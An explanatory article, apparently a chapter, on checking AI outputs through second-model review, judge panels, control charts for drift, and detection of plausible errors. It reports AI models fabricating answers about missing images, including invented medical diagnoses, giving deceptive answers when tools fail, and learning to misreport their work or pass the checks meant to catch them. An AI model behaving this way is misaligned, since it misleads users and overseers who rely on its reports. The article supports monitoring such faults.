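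The value of a second reading therefore depends on how often both go wrong on the same cases. Suppose each of two models misses 20% of the errors in a set of documents. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second model has added nothing. In between,

share missed by both = 4% + 16% × correlation

where the correlation is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. The 16% is 0.2 × 0.8, the variance of an outcome that occurs 20% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 is enough to double the share missed by both, from 4% to 8%.

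### How often two models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

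Tan and colleagues reported a much lower number. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

The two percentages have different denominators. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model gets 30 of those wrong too, with the same wrong answer on 18. The first measure gives an overlap of 18 out of 30, or 60%. Tan and colleagues divide by all of the first model's repeated errors, including those on questions the second model answers correctly, and count a match only if the second model also repeats the error every time. If the first model repeated all 100 of its errors, and the second model repeated 10 of the 18 shared errors every time, their measure would give 10%. Both published figures could therefore describe the same pair of models.

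*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a third denominator, all cases where at least one model is wrong. In the example, comparing the two models' answers would miss 18% of the first model's errors, which is the most useful figure for a developer who plans to make such a comparison.

The tasks also differed. Two models are more likely to agree by chance when they choose from a short list than when they write their own answers, as they did in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Llama 3.1 70B is also five times the size of the Qwen model, so it could probably answer many of the questions that the smaller model got wrong.

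Models' errors can overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

### Having a second model read the answer

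Tan and colleagues used the low overlap to build a better detector of repeated errors, called a cross-model probe. Their original classifier used the internal signals of the model that wrote the answer. The probe also feeds the question and the finished answer into a second model, and another small classifier uses that model's internal signals to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of the two classifiers' estimates, with the weight chosen on separate data.

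Across four models and two question sets, the average AUROC on repeated errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86. When the classifiers were trained on one question set and tested on the other, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83.

Much of this gain may come from the second model's size. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the original classifier scored 0.825. Adding a small model from another family, Llama 3.2 3B, raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. Adding Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869, although that model is from the same family as the one that wrote the answers. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gave no weight to the 7B model's signals.

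The probe requires labelled examples and access to both models' internals. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, describe a simpler check that uses only the probabilities that a second model assigns to each piece of the answer. If the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a second model that knows the right year will give "1942" a low probability. The score is

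surprise = exp(−average of ln p)

where *p* is the probability of each piece of text. Gorbett and Jana compared this score with three alternatives, using small open models. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was more than five percentage points more accurate than the first.

| Method | General knowledge | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | School mathematics |
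|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Comparison with the second model's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Second model asked whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

One answer from a better model was at least as informative as ten from the original model on three of the four sets, and almost as informative on the fourth. Asking the second model for a verdict was barely better than guessing, though larger models do much better at this.

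The second model doesn't always have to be stronger. On the general knowledge questions, the surprise score worked as well with a model of similar accuracy from another family as with a much more accurate one. On trivia, the second model needed factual knowledge that the first lacked. When Qwen2.5-7B checked trivia answers by Mistral 7B, which was about equally accurate, the surprise score had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. Mistral's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers.

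A second model is most useful when asking the first model the same question repeatedly fails to reveal an error. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five small models on ten tasks with long answers. When a model's repeated answers agreed, they differed more from the other models' answers if they were wrong. The researchers ranked the answers better by adding this disagreement between models to the usual measure of variation between samples than by using that measure alone.

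### Reviews of documents with planted errors

Many developers now ask one model to review another's work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a test of this practice on 30 Korean-language texts by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the texts in 900 sessions, and software matched their findings to the planted errors.

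Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, together found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, or 56.7%. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their findings had been independent, the pair would have found about 96 errors, so the two models missed the same errors more often than chance would predict.

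The experiment can't show whether the mixed pair did better because GPT-5.4 differs from Claude or because it is a better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in a single review, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 texts with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Separating the two explanations would require several models of similar ability to review their own texts and one another's.

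The size of the gain is also uncertain. Song's software searched the reviews for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the search may have missed some of their findings. The main comparison also used one of the better mixed pairs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, compared with 30% to 43% for pairs of Claude reviews.

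A different model also makes its own mistakes. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to the reviewer's own training. In most of these, the reviewer flagged a tool or feature connected with Claude as nonexistent. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of planted errors found only slightly, from 56.7% to 58.0%.

### Models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges to decide whether an output meets a requirement or which of two outputs is better. Two 2026 studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much judges' errors overlap.

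*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with those of human annotators on whether research reports and records of coding sessions met 2,458 specific requirements. The human verdicts were treated as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the best judges, and their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding sessions. Peng and colleagues call this overlap surprisingly low and attribute it to differences in strictness. On the coding sessions, for example, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

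If "overlap" means the errors two judges share divided by all the errors either makes, independent judges with these accuracies would overlap by about 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding sessions, so the observed overlap is three to four times as high. Even so, if both judges made equally many errors, the second would repeat only 28% to 34% of the first one's errors and could still detect most of them.

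*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found judges "wrong in the same places". The study compared language models with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Three inexpensive language models judged the 84 cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong verdict. Of their 252 verdicts, 96% repeated Jev's error, whereas about 50% would be expected to if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

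Some of these shared errors may be differences of opinion. The judges rated qualities such as an essay's grammar on a scale. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of them. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, removed requirements that called for subjective judgement, and two groups of annotators labelled the rest independently. The samples also differ, and a judge's most confident errors are probably the most likely to mislead another judge. Across all of Jev's errors, confident or not, repetition still exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of the seven sets of ratings.

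The overlap limited what a second judge could add. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepts the decision model's confident verdicts and sends the others to a language model. With the inexpensive language models, the system was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even though they chose the confidence threshold on the test data. Its main benefit was lower cost.

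Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues simulated a judge that marks an answer right if it matches the judge's own. The judge overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself, and underrated more accurate ones.

### Panels of several judges

If two judges overlap, a developer might try ten. A standard formula converts a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

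equivalent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to a panel that checked product data for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to several panels that chose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
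|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

As a panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1 ÷ correlation. At Kohli's correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. The formula measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. The *SynthAVE* panel still outperformed each of its members, while Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on its main task, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

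Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appears. Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on almost all of them. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but on about 22 of these they were split between the two wrong answers. A majority vote would fail on all 51, but a reviewer who looked at every disagreement would see those 22.

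Pairwise correlations can understate how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. The pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Choosing among the models' answers cannot solve those problems, because none of the answers is correct.

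### When agreement is evidence

The leading models in the table, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were 91% to 93% accurate, and any two of them were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Small open models were right only 66% of the time, which limits their value as checkers even though Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between them and the leading models.

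The table shows what each kind of second judge would add to a first judge that is 92% accurate, if software flags every disagreement. The results are approximate because they come from applying the calculation at the start of this section to the averages reported by Hossain and colleagues.

| Second judge | First judge's errors flagged | Correct verdicts flagged | Flags that are right | Agreed verdicts that are wrong |
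|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical: 92% accurate, independent | 92% | 8% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Leading model: 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 40% | 3.5% | 50% | 5.1% |
| Open model: 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 55% | 33% | 13% | 5.5% |

The open model would flag more of the first judge's errors, but mostly because it disagrees so often. By the odds rule, its flag raises the odds of an error by a factor of 1.7, versus about 11 for the leading model. Independence therefore helps little when the checker is often wrong. When two leading models agree, the chance of an error falls from 8% to about 5%, whereas a developer who assumed the models were independent would expect it to fall below 1%.

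A second model adds useful evidence when it is accurate on the task and often right where the first is wrong. Model names and companies are a poor guide to this, so a developer has to measure it on cases with known answers. This takes more cases than a developer might expect, because only the cases that a model gets wrong help show whether the models fail together. Hossain and colleagues had 400 cases for the three leading models, with about 32 errors each, and the correlation between the models' errors could still have been from 0.42 to 0.68.

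Agreement between two models adds little when both rely on the same faulty source or share a misconception. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that two older models extracting data from published studies were right 94% of the time when they agreed, compared with about 80% for single models. Comparing the two models' answers would still miss the 6% of matching answers that were wrong.

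## Tracking an AI system over time with control charts

The checks on AI outputs described so far, including review by a second model, examine one answer at a time. They will not reveal that an AI system has become slightly worse at everything since last month, just as no rule about individual patients detects a 5% calibration fault. A developer may cause such a change without warning by updating the model, editing its standing instructions or moving it to other hardware. Developers and customers can watch for these changes with a control chart, as laboratories do. They can ask the system a fixed set of questions with known answers on a schedule and plot the score each time.

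### A daily test of 200 questions

Suppose a system usually answers 90% of 200 questions correctly. If every answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, the SD of the score is

SD = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

The lower 3 SD limit is therefore about 83.6%. A sound system scores below it in about 0.3% of runs, or roughly one false alarm a year if the test runs daily.

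Suppose an update lowers the system's true accuracy to 87%. The system now makes 30% more errors, but each run has only about a 9% chance of falling below the limit, so an alarm takes 11 runs on average.

Averaging five runs shortens the wait to detect the fall. The average has an SD of 2.1 ÷ √5, or 0.95 points, so its 3 SD limit is about 87.2%. After the fall, the average is below that limit slightly more than half the time.

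A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart combines runs without fixing their number in advance. It keeps a running total of how far the scores fall short of the usual value, after subtracting a small allowance from each shortfall so that ordinary scatter doesn't accumulate. With a common choice of settings, the allowance is half an SD (1.06 points) and the alarm threshold is four SDs (8.5 points):

new total = old total + (90 − score) − 1.06, or 0 if that is negative

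In this invented series, the system's accuracy drops to 87% after the first run.

| Run | Score | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | −2.06 | 0 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 2.94 | 4.38 |
| 4 | 88.0% | 0.94 | 5.32 |
| 5 | 86.5% | 2.44 | 7.76 |
| 6 | 87.0% | 1.94 | 9.70 (alarm) |

No score comes near 83.6%, but the total passes 8.5 on the fifth run after the change. Detecting a fall of this size with the total takes about five runs on average, less than half as many as with the 3 SD limit, and the two methods have similar false alarm rates.

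A bigger test also helps. With 2,000 questions, the 3 SD limit would be 88%, and a single run would catch the fall about 90% of the time, but it would cost ten times as much. Cost limits public trackers too. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes one that gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, 50 programming tasks a day. A day's score has to change by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for a month's 1,400, so a 3-point fall would usually show up only in the monthly figures.

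The formula for the SD overstates the scatter when every run uses the same questions. It assumes the system has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, but a real system gets most questions right every time and some wrong every time. Suppose it always answers 170 correctly, always gets 10 wrong and has an even chance on the other 20. Its average score is still 90%, but only those 20 answers vary, so the SD is √(20 × 0.25) ÷ 200, or 1.1 points, and the 3 SD limit rises to 86.6%. A developer who used the formula would set the limit too low and miss drops in the score that the correct limit would catch.

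It is better to measure the SD from repeated runs, as laboratories do with control material. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that research on drift in AI models hardly discusses this ordinary variation between runs. The runs should cover several days, because scores can differ more between days than within one, as Claude Opus 5's did on the impossible engineering problems. Limits based on a single day's runs would then be too narrow.

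### Experiments on medical imaging systems

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have tested these charts on AI systems for medical images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues charted the images going into a system, because a model trained on one kind of image may fail on another. They simulated a hospital that processes 100 CT images a day. At most 1% of the images showed the body from an unexpected angle in the first month, and 3% to 5% did in the second.

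A 3 SD chart of the daily average raised one alarm, on day 37, and later averages were back within the limits. A cumulative sum raised an alarm two days after the change. In a similar simulation with chest X-rays, the daily averages moved towards the 3 SD limit without crossing it, while the cumulative sum raised an alarm after one day. Zamzmi and colleagues note that a rule such as two out of three points beyond 2 SD would also have flagged the X-ray change, which is the reason clinical laboratories give for using several rules.

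*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) reports a later FDA-led experiment, which charted the share of examinations that a breast cancer detection system classified as negative. When that share shifted abruptly by 1.5 SD, the cumulative sum detected the shift in five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. These figures are close to those for the 200-question test, where the fall was 1.4 SD. A hospital can choose a different balance between detection speed and false alarms with the FDA researchers' free software, described in DIDSR's *AIM-CU documentation*. The user enters an acceptable false alarm rate and gets the chart settings and the expected delay.

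Both experiments used simulated changes. In hospitals, even a record of what happened to each patient may not reliably show whether a model's prediction was correct. If a model predicts a complication and doctors prevent it, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm. A hospital could chart only the patients whom doctors didn't treat, but these are mostly patients whom the model rated as low risk, and which patients go untreated changes as doctors come to trust the model more.

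### Charting ordinary outputs

Prathapan and colleagues' chart did not require known correct diagnoses, because it tracked the system's ordinary outputs. This method is the AI counterpart of patient-based quality control. For a chatbot, the developer might chart the length of answers, how often the chatbot declines to answer, or how often users ask for a correction.

A change in a chatbot's users can affect these charts, just as a change in the mix of patients affects the laboratory method. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad note that the patient mix can shift with the season or with test-ordering habits. Suppose a chatbot declines 5% of routine questions and 20% of specialist ones, and specialist questions rise from 10% to 30% of the total. The overall rate rises from 6.5% to 9.5%. With 1,000 questions a day, that increase is nearly four SDs, so the chart would raise an alarm even though the chatbot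 hadn't changed. Separate charts for routine and specialist questions would stay flat.

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe an alarm of this kind at the Mayo Clinic, which monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. One control chart showed a sudden peak in how often radiologists accepted or rejected the output of an algorithm that measures body composition. The cause was a new user who wanted a different algorithm's results and was clicking on the wrong entry.

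Other Mayo charts exposed real faults. The weekly number of runs fell to zero for two algorithms, in one case because someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan and the software no longer recognised it. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists' complaints. But the count shows only whether an algorithm is running, so one that outlined the wrong organ every time would still produce a normal count.

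A more elaborate method adjusts for the mix of patients. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried it on two commercial systems that read chest X-rays, with co-authors from the company that makes the monitoring platform. For each finding, they estimated the probability *p* that a system would report it in a patient of that age and sex. They then ran a cumulative sum designed to detect a doubling of the odds. Each X-ray changes the total by

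- ln(2 ÷ (1 + p)) if the system reports the finding
- ln(1 ÷ (1 + p)) if it doesn't

If *p* is 10%, a report adds 0.60 to the total and its absence subtracts 0.10. If *p* is 50%, a report adds only 0.29 and its absence subtracts 0.41. A run of elderly patients with many expected findings therefore affects the total much less than it would affect a simple average.

The charts were run on 898 past X-rays from one English hospital trust and signalled a change for three of the first system's findings and one of the second's. Neither vendor updated its software during the study, so something else must explain the signals, such as chance or differences between patients that age and sex don't capture. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and there were separate charts for every finding, system and direction of change. Forty such charts would give about two false alarms on average.

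Luis and colleagues also charted how often human readers accepted the systems' findings. At a second trust, acceptance rose from about 70% over ten sessions, although no individual reader's chart crossed its limits. The trend could mean that readers had learned when to trust the system or that they had stopped checking it carefully, and the chart can't show which.

This source of information disappears if the AI system reports without a human reader. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists reread a random selection of the X-rays that the system called normal. Rereading gives true error rates, but slowly. If the share of these X-rays with a missed abnormality doubled from 0.5% to 1%, a radiologist who reread 200 a week would find two errors a week, on average, instead of one.

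### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's own account, describes three faults that lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Started | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in English answers, and errors in code |
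| Compiler fault | 25 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next piece of text |

Anthropic fixed the first fault on 4 September but didn't finish the last corrections until the middle of the month. The company's regular evaluations hadn't shown the decline that users were reporting. McAllister explains that the tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another.

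Averaging would have hidden the misrouting in any case. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If the wrong servers answered 60% of test questions correctly instead of 90%, the overall score would have fallen by 0.24 points at first and 4.8 points in the worst hour. No affordable test would detect a fall of 0.24 points. A 200-question test run during the worst hour, on the servers that customers used, would have had about a 28% chance of crossing the 3 SD limit. The misrouting was concentrated among some users, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

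Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, an outside programmer, thought this was the wrong emphasis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes his complaint about an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one component of a program against an exact expected result. His complaint is reasonable for the compiler fault, because a component that must return the most probable item has a definite right answer and can be checked without sampling scatter. However, the fault came and went with unrelated conditions, so a unit test might also have missed it.

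A second episode followed in spring 2026, when three product changes made Claude Code worse, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. One change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a drop of 3%, and the company withdrew the instruction. A single run of 200 questions usually misses a drop of about that size.

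Another of the changes contained a bug that made Claude keep losing its earlier reasoning, but only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A test that runs each question in a new session can't reveal such a fault, however many questions it has.

Outsiders can look for changes in a model without knowing any correct answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single piece of text from a model and compares the average probabilities the model assigns. The method detected changes as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It shows that a model has changed, but not whether it has got worse. It also wouldn't have revealed the faults of spring 2026, because those were in the products built around the model and didn't affect the API, which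 the method uses.

### Where control questions differ from control material

Unlike an analyser, which can't memorise its control material, a language model can learn test questions that appear in its training data. Leading models now score nearly 100% on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* suggests that leaked problems may be part of the reason. On a control chart, a leak would raise the score or hold it steady while performance on new questions fell. Keeping the questions secret helps, but Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that even a secret set stops being independent once its results guide revisions to the system. A team that keeps adjusting a system until its score recovers may improve it only on the test questions.

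Test questions may also differ from real work. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain open-source software reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Scores on such tests could therefore stay steady while qualities that reviewers care about, such as readability, decline.

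For open-ended answers, the score often comes from an AI judge, which can also change over time. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of software that writes medical notes, in which a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. On a chart, that would look like a sharp drop in the quality of the notes. Periodically having the judge rescore a fixed set of answers that clinicians have already graded can show whether its scoring has changed.

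Most AI systems also have no agreed allowable error. Nobody has settled, for example, whether a fall from 90% to 87% matters. If a hospital decided to tolerate a fall of 5 points, the laboratory's sigma calculation would give 5 ÷ 2.1, or about 2.4, for the 200-question test, which is too low for laboratories to rely on simple rules. Reaching a sigma of 6 would take about 1,300 questions. Regulators haven't set such figures either. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the FDA had authorised over 1,000 AI devices when it asked for advice on assessing their performance in use.

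### Whether fixed rules suit complex systems

Some people in laboratory medicine think fixed control rules are outdated. Sten Westgard (2026), in *AI Slop in QC is getting out-of-control*, quotes a commenter who argued that modern laboratory systems are so complex that rules from decades ago have become "limiting". The commenter said that the Westgard rules show that something is wrong but not why, whereas AI can analyse many variables together and even predict failures.

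Westgard replied that laboratories shouldn't lower their standards because of promises. He had found AI-generated teaching graphics full of errors about control charts, and he doubted that AI could interpret a real chart if it couldn't draw a correct one. His examples are good evidence that people publish such graphics unchecked, but drawing a chart is a different task from detecting drift. In the experiments with planted drift, learned methods usually needed fewer patients than conventional averages to detect a fault. The commenter is right that an alarm doesn't identify the cause, although the Mayo Clinic found the causes of its alarms by asking staff what had changed.

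A system can also use a learned model for the measurement and a fixed rule for the alarm. The FDA experiments used a neural network to turn each image into a single number, its similarity to the expected kind of image, and tracked that number on an ordinary control chart. The alarm rule is then simple enough that a hospital can estimate its false alarm rate in advance. The learned model still needs testing. When Zamzmi and colleagues used a network trained without labels, the 3 SD limit caught only 1.4% of the individual CT images taken from the wrong angle. With a network trained on labelled examples of both correct and wrong-angle images, the same limit caught 98% but also flagged 15% of the correct images.

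## Errors produced to look plausible

When staff swap two blood tubes, the wrong result passes a delta check only if the two patients happen to have similar values. But a language model's wrong answers tend to have the same form as right ones, because training teaches it to produce likely text. Developers may also reward a model for passing the checks that are supposed to catch its errors.

An error can look plausible just because the model was trained on realistic text, as when it gives an author a false birth year that fits the author's period. It can also look plausible because of selection, when software or training discards outputs that fail a check and keeps those that pass, including wrong ones. In other cases a person fabricates an output to deceive. The cause affects how much a new check will help. An error that is only a by-product of training may well fail the new check. But if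 the developer also uses that check for selection, the remaining errors will be ones that pass it.

### Invented citations

Citations are easy to imitate because they have a fixed form, usually an author, a title, a publisher and a year. A model trained on millions of them can write a new one in which every part is realistic. That citation will pass a format rule and a range rule on the year. Looking it up exposes the error, because no such work exists or the real one has a different title or author.

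The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists legal decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court filings, mostly citations to cases that don't exist. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The list grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since then.

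These counts don't give an error rate. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the list leaves out false citations that nobody looked up. There is also no count of the filings that lawyers prepare with AI.

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each other's citations, but readers of research papers and business reports have less. Invented citations have passed expert review. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that more than 100 were found in papers accepted by that conference.

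In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on companies' use of AI. Its citations show how much a lookup can and can't reveal. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 pointed to a real source but altered its title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether each of the 33 traceable sources supported the claim attached to it. The table combines both sets of judgements.

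| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

A lookup that compared only titles, authors and dates would have passed the five accurate citations, although only one of their sources fully supported the claim. It would also have flagged 11 citations whose sources supported the claim. Finding unsupported claims required someone to read the sources.

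GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it benefits from finding such errors. However, The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* says the Financial Times verified the errors, and that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the report's claims about them. KPMG has since removed the report, according to the trade publication Going Concern. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool wrote the citations, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed.

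Simpler rules could have caught a few of these errors. The KPMG report cites a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, which weren't on the market until years later, so a rule comparing dates could have flagged the claim. A cross-field rule could also have caught a contradiction in a 2025 report that EY Canada later recalled. According to AB magazine, an accountancy publication, the report's summary put the market for loyalty points at over $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of the points unused, but later pages gave the same figure for the unused points alone.

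### Questions about missing images

Laboratories sometimes run a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance they are measuring. The instrument should read zero, so any other reading must come from the instrument or the procedure. The equivalent test for a language model is to ask about an image that isn't there, since the correct response is always that the image is missing.

When OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, its o3 model still gave confident answers to 86.7% of the questions. Most of these answers would probably have passed a range rule, since a chart can show almost any number. OpenAI says reasoning models may learn to misreport what they have done, or to sound too certain, because such answers can earn rewards in training.

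For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added training tasks with missing content or broken tools, and rewarded the model for reporting that it couldn't complete them. GPT-5 answered only 9% of the questions whose images had been removed. When its web browsing tool returned only errors, it gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3.

The improvement didn't last in later models. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the questions about removed images. GPT-5.2 answered 54% with lenient format instructions and 88.8% with strict ones. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no valid way to report a missing image.

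In this case, a formatting rule made the errors more common. Software that requires a number should also accept "image missing", for the same reason that it shouldn't record a missing troponin result as normal. The test is weak evidence about other kinds of error. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on missing images, but it gave deceptive answers in ordinary conversations much less often (1.6% compared with 7.7%).

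In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models from several companies, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked the models about missing images in 20 categories, from medical scans to everyday photographs. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of a kind common in AI evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

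The medical answers were biased towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, such as a chest X-ray or an electrocardiogram, 200 times each without supplying the image. It named a disease, such as a heart attack or skin cancer, more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. A failed upload could therefore produce a false diagnosis that looks like any other report.

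Correct answers can also hide a failure to use the image. On six standard tests, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the images were missing. They could often answer from clues in the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It scored over 10% higher than radiologists on new questions from the same collection.

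Developers can test for this by asking each question with and without the image. If the answers hardly change, the model isn't relying on the image, even if its answers are accurate. Developers also need to test questions with images and known answers, because a model that always reported a missing image would pass every test in which the image was left out.

### Accounts made to balance

Bookkeepers compare a company's accounts with its bank statement because the two should agree. This cross-result check works well against accidental errors, which rarely cancel out exactly. It is much less reliable when the program that keeps the accounts can also add entries until the accounts match the statement.

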